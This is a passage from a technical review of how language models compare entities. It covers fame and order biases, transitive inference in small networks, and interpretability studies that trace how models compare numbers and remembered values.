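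Reversing an identity statement such as "A is B" only requires swapping the two sides, but reversing "A is larger than B" also requires changing "larger" to "smaller" to keep it true. A model might therefore fail because it handles the opposite word badly, not because it stores the sentence in one direction.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) discusses an older test of this step, in which researchers judged models to be lacking if they didn't infer from "X is more Y than Z" that "Z is less Y than X". Weissweiler and colleagues object that English doesn't follow this rule for every X, Y and Z. For example, "Anne is more cheerful than careful" doesn't imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne. The rule does hold for river lengths, so the objection has little force there. But if a model fails when "A is longer than B" isn't in the prompt,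 then before attributing the failure to its memory, it is worth checking that the model can apply the rule when the prompt includes that sentence.

A model can also infer the answer from the lengths themselves, whereas no other fact it has learned about Daphne Barrington would reveal which film she directed. If it has learned the lengths of the Rhine and the Irtysh, it can work out that the Rhine is shorter, even if its training text only called the Irtysh longer or never compared the two. Therefore, if a model is equally accurate in both directions on pairs that the training text compares in only one, that is evidence that it is not relying on remembered sentences. This would not by itself establish genuine comparison, since the model could also be applying a rule about fame in both directions.

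### Famous names first

A model can treat equivalent statements differently for reasons unrelated to any particular training sentence. He et al. tested four relations that hold in both directions: being married, being siblings, sharing a border and being twin towns. For example, they asked whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then swapped the names and asked again. Only the order of the names changes, so a preference for "larger" over "smaller" can't explain any difference in the answers.

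The table covers true facts from Wikidata that each involve two names. It gives the share that OLMo2-32B accepted as true when one name appeared at least 100,000 times in OLMo's training text and the other appeared at most about 1,000 times.

| Relation | Famous name first | Obscure name first |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Siblings | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twin towns | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

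All the differences except the one for borders are statistically significant. These results come from facts that Wikidata records with the famous name first, but the pattern also held for a separate set recorded in the opposite order. For siblings, the difference shrank from 11.1 points to 4.8 and then 0.7 as mentions of the less famous sibling rose towards 100,000. When both names had more than 100,000 mentions, none of the four relations showed a significant difference. Models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same trend.

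He and colleagues suggest that famous people and places appear more often as the subject of a sentence, so models are more used to facts in that form, but they did not check this by counting subjects and objects separately. A simpler possible explanation is that models say "yes" more readily when a question opens with a famous name. Every fact in the test was true, and a fact counted as recognised if the model said "yes" for any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names, so this bias would produce the same table even if the model recognised no more facts. Asking about false marriages between equally famous and obscure people would separate this bias from an ability to tell true facts from false ones.

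Either explanation would matter for comparative questions. A model might accept "Everest is taller than Gangkhar Puensum" more readily than "Gangkhar Puensum is shorter than Everest" because Everest comes first, even if it was trained on neither sentence.

### Other causes of directional asymmetry

Lehmann and colleagues found that models tend to be less accurate when asked for the smaller entity. This could happen if models were repeating memorized sentences, most of which used "larger", but several other causes would have the same effect.

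The word "smaller" may be less familiar to models. *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023) trained models to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. In the training questions, "more" appeared much more often than "fewer" and "less" combined, and the models were less accurate on "fewer". The questions could be answered from the pictures without recalling any facts, so remembered comparisons can't explain the lower accuracy.

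People also show what psychologists call the semantic congruity effect. They choose the larger of two large things faster than the smaller, and the smaller of two small things faster than the larger. A model could acquire a similar pattern from human writing. The effect depends on where the pair lies on the scale, not on which sentence the training text contained.

Always choosing the more famous entity can also make a model look good at "larger" questions and bad at "smaller" ones. At the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo2-32B, how often the training text mentioned each entity was the best predictor of the model's choices in eight of Chan and colleagues' nine tasks with the "smaller" type of wording. Choosing the more frequently mentioned entity is usually wrong in those tasks.

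| Cause | Where the advantage appears | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered sentence | In the wording and order of that sentence, for that pair | Compare with matched pairs that have no such sentence |
| "Larger" is the commoner word | In "larger" questions, for all pairs | Include pairs that the text compares using "smaller" |
| Semantic congruity | In "larger" for two large things, "smaller" for two small ones | Match pairs by their place on the scale |
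| Choice of the famous entity | In "larger" if the larger entity is more famous, otherwise in "smaller" | Use conflict pairs or pairs of equal fame |
| Famous name first | In questions that open with the famous name | Use pairs of equal fame |
| Order bias | In one position, for all pairs | Ask every question in both orders |

Pairs that the training text compares using "smaller" are especially useful for separating memory of the text's wording from a general advantage on "larger" questions. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of "larger" questions and 78 per cent of "smaller" questions correctly for pairs that the text compares using "larger", a difference of 12 points. For similar pairs that the text compares using "smaller", it scores 84 per cent on "larger" questions and 82 per cent on "smaller" questions, a difference of 2 points. If the general advantage of "larger" is the same in both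 groups, it is 7 points, and the wording of the training sentence adds 5 points to the difference in the first group and subtracts 5 in the second. A researcher who tested only the first group might have attributed all 12 points to memory.

However, writers don't choose their words at random. They may use "larger" mostly for large things and begin with the entity that interests them more. Training a model on sentences about invented entities avoids this problem, because the researcher can randomly choose which word each sentence uses and which name comes first.

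### Elephants and mice

Comparisons between everyday objects pose a different problem for the account. People rarely write down what everyone knows, a tendency called reporting bias, so the easiest comparisons, such as that an elephant is larger than a mouse, may be scarce in print. If models relied only on remembered sentences, they could do worse on an elephant and a mouse than on two mountains whose heights people like to compare.

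To compare objects that text may not compare directly, *How Large Are Lions?* (Elazar et al., 2019) used measurements from web text to build a range of typical values for each object, then compared the ranges. On a cleaned version of an older set of comparisons, this method scored 80 per cent, against 87 per cent for the best existing model, which had trained on examples from the set. On a new set of object comparisons, it scored 61 per cent, against 57 per cent for earlier methods.

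The older set also contained odd questions, such as whether a lady is larger than a step or a wife larger than a ship. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could answer these from the similarity of "lady" and "wife" to words like "person". Keeping the exact pairs out of the training data is therefore not enough to rule out remembered comparisons, because a model can reuse the answer for a similar pair.

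## What can a model say about pairs it was never trained on?

When researchers write a model's training text themselves, using invented people or objects, they know exactly which comparisons the model was trained on. They usually assign the values at random so that the names give no clue to the right answer.

Such experiments can test whether a model can compare A with B after learning only separate facts about each, such as that A is 40 and B is 25. They can also test whether it can compare A with C after learning only that A ranks above B and B above C.

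### Comparing separately stored facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote five biographies for each of 100,000 invented people, varying the wording and sentence order. The biographies gave details such as birth date and university major. After training on them, a small model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 could state nearly every birth date and 98 per cent of the majors.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a narrower task, using comparison questions about half of the people. They tested it on the other half. One question was whether a person's birthday fell in a later month than someone else's. Another was whether a person had studied a "luckier" subject, according to a made-up ranking of 100 subjects from computer science (0) to music (99). The researchers trained one version of the model only on direct answers and another on a mixture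 in which half the examples wrote out the two months or subjects before the answer.

| Attribute | Always answering "no" | Direct answer | Direct answer after mixed practice | Months or subjects written out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Subject | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |

The last column shows that the model had learned the ranking of subjects, and it had also learned what nearly everyone had studied. But it could hardly combine the two unless it wrote the subjects down first. In a larger version of the experiment, direct comparisons of subjects were barely better than chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

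Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this weakness may be inherent to language models and hard to overcome by making them larger. They found that GPT-4 could state celebrities' birth dates 99 per cent of the time, but could tell which of two people was born earlier only 71.1 per cent of the time for births between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent for births between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the model had seen fewer examples from 1900 to 1910. But the test on that decade was also much harder, because two random dates within it are less than four years apart on average, compared with about 17 years for the longer period.

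Later results have weakened this conclusion. GPT-4.1 ordered pairs of events without error in Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's tests, and the larger models in Lehmann and colleagues' study beat chance while replying with only a name. The made-up ranking was also unusually hard because the biographies contained no clues to it, whereas ordinary text contains many clues that 4,000 km is more than 1,000 km.

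### A network that learned to compare

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small network can learn to compare stored facts without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 1,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, each with one of 20 ordered values, for a total of 20,000 facts. The researchers kept a tenth of these facts out of every training comparison. In their main experiment, the training text included 7.2 comparisons for each of the other facts, or about 130,000 in all, which is less than 1 per cent of the possible comparisons.

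The network soon answered the training comparisons correctly but did badly on new ones. It learned to answer new comparisons only after much longer training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then it could also compare values from the facts that had never been used in a training comparison.

To see how the network compared ages, Wang and colleagues swapped hidden states between runs and recorded which swaps changed the answer. In the lower layers, the network explicitly recalled each entity's value at that entity's own token. The upper layers then compared the two values and selected "younger", "older" or "same age".

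The layout of this circuit explains why the network could still compare the withheld facts. It looks up both values in the same lower layers, so it can find a fact there even if that fact never appeared in a comparison during training. For a two-step question such as "When was Barack's wife born?", the network has to find Michelle before it can look up her birth year. It does this second lookup in the upper layers, where it stores a fact only if training has used that fact as a second step. On two-step questions built from withheld facts, the network failed even after 2 million training steps.

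Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. A network that memorises must store the 20,000 facts and the 130,000 comparisons, while one that compares needs only the facts and a rule. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours the method that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the network learned to compare sooner when the training text had more comparisons per fact.

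The order of training is a plausible reason why this network succeeded where the one trained on biographies failed, though neither study isolates the cause. Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons from the start, so the network could store each value where a comparison could use it. Allen-Zhu and Li introduced comparisons only after the model had stored the facts. Commercial models also learn from a mixture, but ordinary text surely contains far fewer than seven comparisons for every stated length.

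Later work qualifies the link between grokking and the circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied two-step questions in transformers that share parameters across layers. It found that a network can grok without using such a circuit and can form one without grokking. If the same is true of comparisons, high accuracy on new pairs isn't enough to show that a network recalls two values and compares them.

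### From neighbours to a scale

Transitive inference means working out that A is above C from "A is above B" and "B is above C". Psychologists have long tested it in children and animals. With only three items, a child can answer without inference, because A has always been the taller one and C never has. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* recounts, Bryant and Trabasso therefore trained children on four pairs made from five rods: AB, BC, CD and DE. They could then ask about B and D, each of which had been the taller rod in one pair and the shorter in another.

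Suppose a network answers by adding a score for the first item to a score for the second:

$$f(A,B) = g(A) + h(B)$$

A positive total means "A is above B". If swapping the items always reverses the sign of the total, then an item compared with itself must score zero. So $h(A) = -g(A)$ for every item, and writing $u$ for $g$ gives

$$f(A,B) = u(A) - u(B)$$

Each item now has a single number, which is its place on a scale. Training on neighbours makes $u(A) - u(B)$ and $u(B) - u(C)$ positive. Adding the two gives

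$$f(A,C) = [u(A) - u(B)] + [u(B) - u(C)] > 0$$

The network therefore has to rank A above C, even though no training example includes that pair. It also can't learn a circular order, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the three differences always add up to zero.

A network that stores each pair as a unit has a separate number $t(A,B)$ for every pair. Training on AB and BC sets two of these numbers and leaves $t(A,C)$ unchanged, so the network can only guess how A and C compare. It can, however, easily learn a circular order.

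This argument depends on the relation being an ordering. Additive scores can't represent "is the same length as". Suppose A and B have the same length, and C and D share a different length. Then $f(A,B)$ and $f(C,D)$ must be positive, and $f(A,D)$ and $f(C,B)$ must be negative. But $f(A,B)+f(C,D)$ and $f(A,D)+f(C,B)$ both equal $g(A)+g(C)+h(B)+h(D)$, which can't be both positive and negative. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) draws this distinction and finds that simple networks fail to extend "same as" relations to new pairs.

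### Five items, worked through

Real networks can do some of both. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analysed the case mathematically for a simplified kind of network. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extend the theory and write the score as

$$f(A,B) = u(A) - u(B) + t(A,B)$$

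Among all the ways of fitting the training pairs exactly, the network settles on the one with the smallest weights, which means the smallest value of

$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sum u^2 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum t^2$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the network represents a pair as a unit rather than as two separate items. A common type of network with one hidden layer has an $\alpha$ of about 0.15.

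Suppose we train a model on the four neighbouring pairs among five items, A to E, with a target score of 1 for each pair. With $\alpha = 0$, the items get positions 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. With $\alpha = 0.15$, they get roughly 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08, and the pair terms make up the rest of each training score.

| Pair | Items only ($\alpha = 0$) | Mostly items ($\alpha = 0.15$) | Pairs only ($\alpha = 1$) |
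|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.08 | 0 |
| B and E | 3 | 1.54 | 0 |
| A and E | 4 | 2.16 | 0 |

The middle column gives the correct answer for every new pair. In the theory, this holds for any $\alpha$ below 1, although the scores for new pairs shrink as $\alpha$ rises. The training examples don't require this result, since a table of four stored pairs would fit them just as well. The network learns positions instead because each position helps with two neighbouring pairs, which keeps the weights small.

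### What trained networks do

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained a two-layer transformer on seven images of handwritten characters in a fixed order. They trained it only on neighbouring pairs, but it did better than chance on pairs at every distance and was more accurate when the items were further apart in the order. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, report the same effect of distance in networks they trained from scratch.

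When the order changed with every example and the prompt listed the neighbouring pairs, the transformer instead learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It was accurate on neighbours but showed no transitive inference. It beat chance on pairs that included the top or bottom item, but it could do this by tracking which items always won or always lost, a shortcut that Bryant and Trabasso's design avoids. When training included more distant pairs, the transformer learned to infer their order, so it had failed because of what training rewarded, not because it was unable to do the task.

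The first result may not carry over to language models, because Geerts and colleagues fed each pair to the network as a single joined list of numbers. A network can easily process such a list by adding up a contribution from each half, which favours additive scores. A language model instead reads the two names at different places in a sentence.

Cheng and Lippl therefore tested four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5. They fine-tuned each on rankings of nine sports teams, some of them invented. Every training question asked whether one team would beat its neighbour in the ranking. The models generally did better than chance on pairs of teams they had never seen compared, including pairs from the middle of the ranking. This is stronger evidence than Chan and colleagues' experiment with withheld pairs of countries, because each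 team had at most two opponents in training.

Models did worse when fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and the smallest Llama did particularly badly. Allen-Zhu and Li also used LoRA, but they report that full fine-tuning worked even worse, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain their result.

Correct answers about new pairs do not show how a network reached them. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that all learned to generalise, but through different internal solutions, some of which predicted different behaviour.

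### What a comparative sentence can teach

These experiments suggest that training on "The Irtysh is longer than the Rhine" might give a model an answer to repeat, but it might also move the two rivers apart on the scale that the model uses for every other river. In the example with $\alpha = 0.15$, positions contribute 0.62 of the score of 1 for A and B, and the stored pair contributes 0.38. A network can therefore both recite and compare in the same answer, even for a pair it was trained on.

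A model can also learn an entity's value from comparisons with other entities. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues left the withheld entities' values out of the training text and instead compared those entities with others whose values the text stated, using about 54 comparisons for each missing value. The network then compared the withheld entities with one another at 99.3 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 33.3 per cent. It also gave most of the missing values correctly when asked for them directly.

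This complicates the proposal to search a corpus for comparative sentences and check whether models do better on the pairs those sentences mention. A sentence comparing the Irtysh with the Ob could also improve a model's answer about the Irtysh and the Rhine, which would shrink the difference between mentioned and unmentioned pairs. The sentences could therefore have an effect even if the difference is small. A large difference would show only that storing the pair itself adds some benefit.

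False sentences in training may be more revealing, because an error that spreads from the false pair to other pairs is evidence of a shared scale. A model that only recites would get only the false pair wrong. Cheng and Lippl added one exception to a ranking of nine, placing the sixth item above the fourth. According to their theory, this can distort the scale enough for a network to put the seventh item above the third, a pair that no training example compares. Some of the language models made systematic errors on pairs that spanned the exception.

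What a model learns this way may depend on seeing every training comparison in both orders, as in Cheng and Lippl's training. If the larger item always came first, a network could fit every example by favouring the first item, without learning anything about the items. Even with varied wording, the reversal curse gives reason to doubt that a model learns as much from a sentence in one order as from both.

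The other limit is that comparisons fix relative positions only among the items they connect. Suppose a model learned about river length only from two ranked lists of five, one for Asia and one for Central and Western Europe, with each river compared only to those next to it on its list. A purely additive network would centre both lists on zero. The Rhine, second on its list, would get +1, and the Irtysh, fifth on its list, would get −2, so the network would wrongly answer that the Rhine is longer. Adding "The Irtysh is longer than the Danube" would join the lists into one ranking of ten and put the Irtysh two places above the Rhine, even though the sentence doesn't mention the Rhine.

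## What does each account predict inside the model, and what has been found there?

If a model places rivers on a shared scale of length, its hidden states should contain that scale, and changing a river's position on it should change the model's answers. The other accounts also predict patterns of internal activity, some of which are easy to mistake for a scale of length.

### What to look for

If a model genuinely compares two entities, its hidden states must contain information about the relevant attribute for both. The model must combine this information at the second name or later, and its answer must depend on the difference between the two.

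Moving either the Irtysh or the Rhine up the scale should make the model more likely to name that river. Moving both by the same amount should have no effect. If the question asks for the shorter river, moving a river up should make the model less likely to name it. These predictions help to rule out an intervention that merely makes the model say "yes" more often, because its effect would not cancel when both rivers are moved or reverse when the question asks for the shorter one.

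The fame account predicts that the model has a signal at each name for how famous it is, and that this signal drives the choice. If the model compares the two signals, the process differs from genuine comparison only in that it compares fame instead of size or age. The order bias account predicts a signal that favours one position and stays the same when the names change.

Sentence memory predicts a response that is specific to the pair. Let $s(A,B)$ be the model's internal evidence that A is longer than B. If that evidence is a difference between two positions on a scale, then for any four rivers

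$$s(A,B) + s(C,D) - s(A,D) - s(C,B) = 0$$

because the positions cancel out, as does any constant preference for the first-named river. A remembered sentence about A and B adds something to $s(A,B)$ alone, so the total is no longer zero. A researcher would have to measure the evidence before the model turns it into a verdict. With rivers of length 4, 3, 2 and 1, verdicts recorded as +1 or −1 give a total of 2, even if the model remembers no sentences at all.

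| Account | Internal signature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine comparison | Information about both entities meets, and the answer follows the difference | Traced for written numbers, and for invented facts in a small network; partly observed for remembered birth and death years |
| Fame | A fame signal at each name drives the choice | Related recognition signals observed; their effect on comparisons only predicted |
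| Order bias | A position signal that is the same for all entities | Observed in reward models; only predicted for comparisons of named entities |
| Sentence memory | An extra response to one particular pair | Only predicted |

The evidence on order bias comes from the experiment on reward models, which reduced the bias by removing a direction associated with position. The probe that Arcuschin and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.3 70B did concern comparative questions, but it predicted a different bias, a lean towards "yes" or "no".

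### Attribute directions for a single entity

The work on remembered values began with questions about one entity at a time. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and took the hidden state at the last token of the name. For each of six attributes, they sampled 1,000 well-known entities and used partial least squares to predict the number that the model would state. They measured the fit with

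$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the stated number, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For Llama 2 13B, $R^2$ reached 0.91 for birth year and at least 0.79 for every other attribute except elevation, where it was 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the numbers among the entities, the method found nothing.

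They then pushed the hidden states of 100 other entities along these directions. As they pushed harder along one birth-year direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. The results for population were less orderly. Llama 2 13B normally gives the German town of Zittau 40,000 inhabitants, but as the push increased, its answer jumped to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which look like figures for China and the whole world.

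A good fit did not guarantee a strong effect. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated number was 0.88 for elevation, which had the worst fit, 0.84 for birth year, and only 0.65 for population, which had a good fit.

The pushes also affected other attributes. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted attribute and 0.53 for the others. Some of this is reasonable, since people who are born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that several attributes may also share a generic scale from small to large. A push meant to increase the model's answer for a river's length might then also increase its answers for the river's population or importance.

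### Remembered years in comparative questions

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model with Einstein's and Popper's positions in the right order correctly answers which of them was born earlier. El-Shangiti and colleagues studied this question in Llama 3 8B and repeated the birth-year experiment on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers kept only entities whose birth year, death year or latitude the model could state, then asked 5,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. With the best of ten wordings, Llama was right 75.6 per cent of the time on births, 74.8 per cent on deaths and 56 per cent on latitude. They then discarded the comparisons Llama got wrong and fitted a regression with five components to the hidden states at the names. $R^2$ was above 0.8 for all three attributes.

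An $R^2$ of 0.8 leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45 per cent, of the standard deviation. If birth years in the sample had a standard deviation of 100 years, the probe would typically miss by about 45 years. That is accurate enough to put Napoleon before Messi, but not to reliably order Ronaldo and Messi, who were born two years apart. Some of the probe's accuracy might also come from people's occupations, since professional footballers are all fairly recent.

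For the intervention, the researchers left the first name alone and pushed the hidden state at the last token of the second name along $v$, the first of the five components. They measured the effect as the share of answers that changed,

$$EI = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[f(x_i) \neq f'(x_i)]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's normal answer to question $i$ and $f'(x_i)$ is its answer after the push. For births and deaths, pushes along $v$ changed clearly more answers than pushes in random directions. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the advantage over random directions was much smaller.

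The latitude result may be the most informative. Latitude could be read from the hidden states, but the model could hardly use it to compare two places, and pushing the hidden states along the latitude direction had little effect. This would be expected if the intervention detects whether the model uses information, not just whether the hidden states contain it.

The birth and death results are harder to interpret because the measure counts every changed answer, whichever way it changed. When the question is whether A was born before B, moving B's birth later should only change "no" to "yes". Even if every change was from "no" to "yes", the push might have made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the dates. Asking whether A was born *after* B would separate these explanations, but all ten wordings of the birth question were about whether A was older. The death and latitude questions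 were also worded in only one direction.

Keeping only correct answers doesn't ensure that the model compared anything. If Llama either knew the answer to a question or guessed, about a third of its correct answers on births and almost four fifths of those on latitude were lucky guesses.

### How a model compares two written numbers

Researchers know much more about how a model compares numbers given in the prompt. Hanna and colleagues (2023) traced a comparison circuit in GPT-2 but struggled to prove that the circuit used the model's orderly internal arrangement of numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did so for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They gave the model one solved example and then asked it to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different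 two-digit numbers.

Hindupur and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at each number encodes its size along a direction. The numbers also form a curve in the space of hidden states, but the comparison mostly relies on the straight direction.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.
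3. The model adds the copied information to what is already there. The sum is $v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert size into distance. Every pair of numbers is now a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest.
4. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited parts of this plane. Some detect that the numbers are in a certain range, and others compare them within that range.
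5. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these signals into a comparison that works across the whole range. They write the verdict along a single direction, which records whether the first or second number is larger.

To test the steps, the researchers ran the model on two questions and copied one piece of internal information from the first run into the second. In one example, the first question had 99 and 61, and the second had 12 and 61. After they copied the size of 99 into the second run, the model answered "12". It had treated the first number as the larger one, then read off the number in that position. The table shows how often copying changed the answer in this way, in 400 test cases for each column.

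| Copied information | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number, at that number | 94% | – |
| Size of the first number, in the attention head's output | 46% | – |
| Size of the second number | – | 79% |
| Both sizes, on the shared plane | 81% | 95% |
| Verdict after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

The 94 per cent result is weaker evidence than the 79 per cent result. The direction for the first number came from a search for one that would change the answer, and such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Copying the entire hidden state at the first number, which includes that direction, worked only 7 per cent of the time. The direction for the second number, which gave the 79 per cent, was chosen only because the hidden states varied most along it.

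The researchers had good reason not to search for a direction at the second number, because when they tried it, the direction they found partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number. The direction that El-Shangiti and colleagues used could have the same problem. In random pairs drawn evenly from a range, the second number's value has a correlation of about 0.58 with whether it is the larger one, so a regression on the value can easily pick up some of the outcome too.

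Holding those 12 neurons fixed, out of 37,888 in the two layers, greatly weakened the effect of changing the numbers' positions on the plane. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the directions they found are necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the answer. Russin and colleagues tested necessity more directly by erasing a direction for rank. The copying experiments used only numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits, so they don't show how the model compares 47 with 43.

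These findings suggest that order bias could be a constant shift along the direction that encodes the model's answer as "first" or "second". Such a shift would favour one position whatever the items are. This model makes no mistakes on two-digit numbers, so finding the shift would require a harder task.

### Does the same machinery compare remembered values?

No published study appears to have traced both recall and comparison in a large language model. Wang and colleagues traced both in a small network, but they had trained it on about seven comparisons for each invented fact. El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the position of one remembered value but did not trace how the model combines it with the other.

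Two studies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest that the model may compare birth years with the same machinery it uses for written numbers. Pushing along the birth-year direction at the second name had an effect up to about layer 16, then suddenly had none. The model compares written numbers at the second number and finishes in layer 15. If it used the same machinery for birth years, changing a year after that point would be too late to have an effect.

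This is weak evidence, because the effect also faded around layer 16 in Mistral, and models often move facts about an entity away from its name in the middle layers, whatever the question. Qwen also did poorly on the birth-year task. It gave correct answers in the right format to at most 58 per cent of the questions, and to less than 10 per cent with four of the ten wordings.

A direct test would examine the parts of the model that Hindupur and colleagues identified. For a question about the Rhine and the Irtysh, a researcher could check whether the same attention head copies information from one name to the other, and whether the rivers' positions along the number directions match their lengths. If so, holding the 12 neurons fixed should disrupt the choice between the rivers. The test could also distinguish the two forms of genuine comparison. A model that recalls "1,230" and "4,248" should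 compare them using the same parts it uses for written numbers, while a model that reads the rivers' positions on a separate scale of length might not use those parts.

A failed test would be hard to interpret, because the researchers found most of these parts using two-digit numbers, and most rivers in an atlas have three- or four-digit lengths. The researchers repeated only one analysis with three-digit numbers, the one of how the model represents each number.

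### Rough cues in comparisons of visible quantities

Even when both quantities are in the question, a model may not compare them exactly. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The right answer depends on the margin

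$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are to base 10. Here the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Sasaki and colleagues used linear regression to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, measured by the difference in log probability. The table shows the share of variance that different predictors explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Near ties are pairs in which the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

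| Predictors | All pairs | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths converted to the same unit | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences in number and in unit size | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| All the cues tested except the true margin | 89% | 69% |

A model that relied only on which number is larger and which unit is larger would have to treat 110 cm against 1.2 m the same as 110 cm against 0.9 m, because in both pairs the first length has the larger number and the smaller unit. It would get one of the pairs wrong, since 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m but longer than 0.9 m.

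The 2 per cent for the true margin proves little by itself, because even a perfect model could produce a low figure. Suppose such a model always prefers the larger length equally strongly, and the margins are spread evenly from −6 to 6. A straight line fitted to all pairs would explain only about 5 per cent of the variance in the model's preferences among near ties, because the line changes little across that range while the preferences reverse when the margin changes sign.

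The 76 per cent is much better evidence, but it also needs a correction. When both lengths have the same unit, the larger number is always the right answer, so the signs would predict a perfect model's choices too. If the numbers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two in five near ties would have matching units, and the signs would explain about 40 per cent of a perfect model's preferences. Qwen probably relies heavily on the two rough cues, given that its figure is well above 40 per cent and given its loss of accuracy near zero.

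The researchers also copied the part of the model's internal activity that represents the difference between the numbers in one question and the part that represents the difference between the units in another, then inserted both into its activity on a third question. The model's answers matched the inserted content more often in this test than when the researchers inserted representations of lengths in a common unit or of the separate numbers and units. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit.

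These interventions support only part of the explanation. Sasaki and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it matched the sign of the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule for comparing lengths. The result therefore suggests that the model represents number and unit differences separately and combines them, but not that it reduces them to rough cues. The implants also had 1,024 dimensions in total, whereas most of Hindupur and colleagues' implants had one or two.

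Adding up rough cues can work well, so it makes sense that a model would do it. For example, eight neurons could test whether a two-digit number is at least 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The number 60 passes five of these tests and 10 passes none, so subtracting one count from the other shows that 60 is larger. But 47 and 43 both pass three tests, so they tie. Training could add finer tests for particular ranges until few ties remain. The neurons that respond to limited ranges in Qwen2.5 seem to work somewhat like this, and they are good enough to get every two-digit pair right.

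A model can therefore use rough cues and still make a genuine comparison. If it adds cues from the number and the unit, it is crudely comparing lengths, whereas comparing the numbers alone would be a shortcut. Mixed units may also be a problem when a model relies on remembered values, for example if it has learned the Rhine's length as 1,230 km and the Irtysh's as 2,640 miles.

### Recognition and fame inside the model

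Fame, unlike these cues, contains no part of the length. To show that it drives a comparison, researchers would first have to find it in the hidden states. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a related signal, whether the model knows a name, in the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many directions, with only a few active at once. Some directions were active almost only at the end of names that the model knew, and others almost only at names that it didn't. The same directions separated known from unknown names for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

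When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the "known" direction, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

Recognition in this sense is slightly different from fame. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the cases in between. The Rhine and the Irtysh could easily both count as known, although the Rhine is much more famous.

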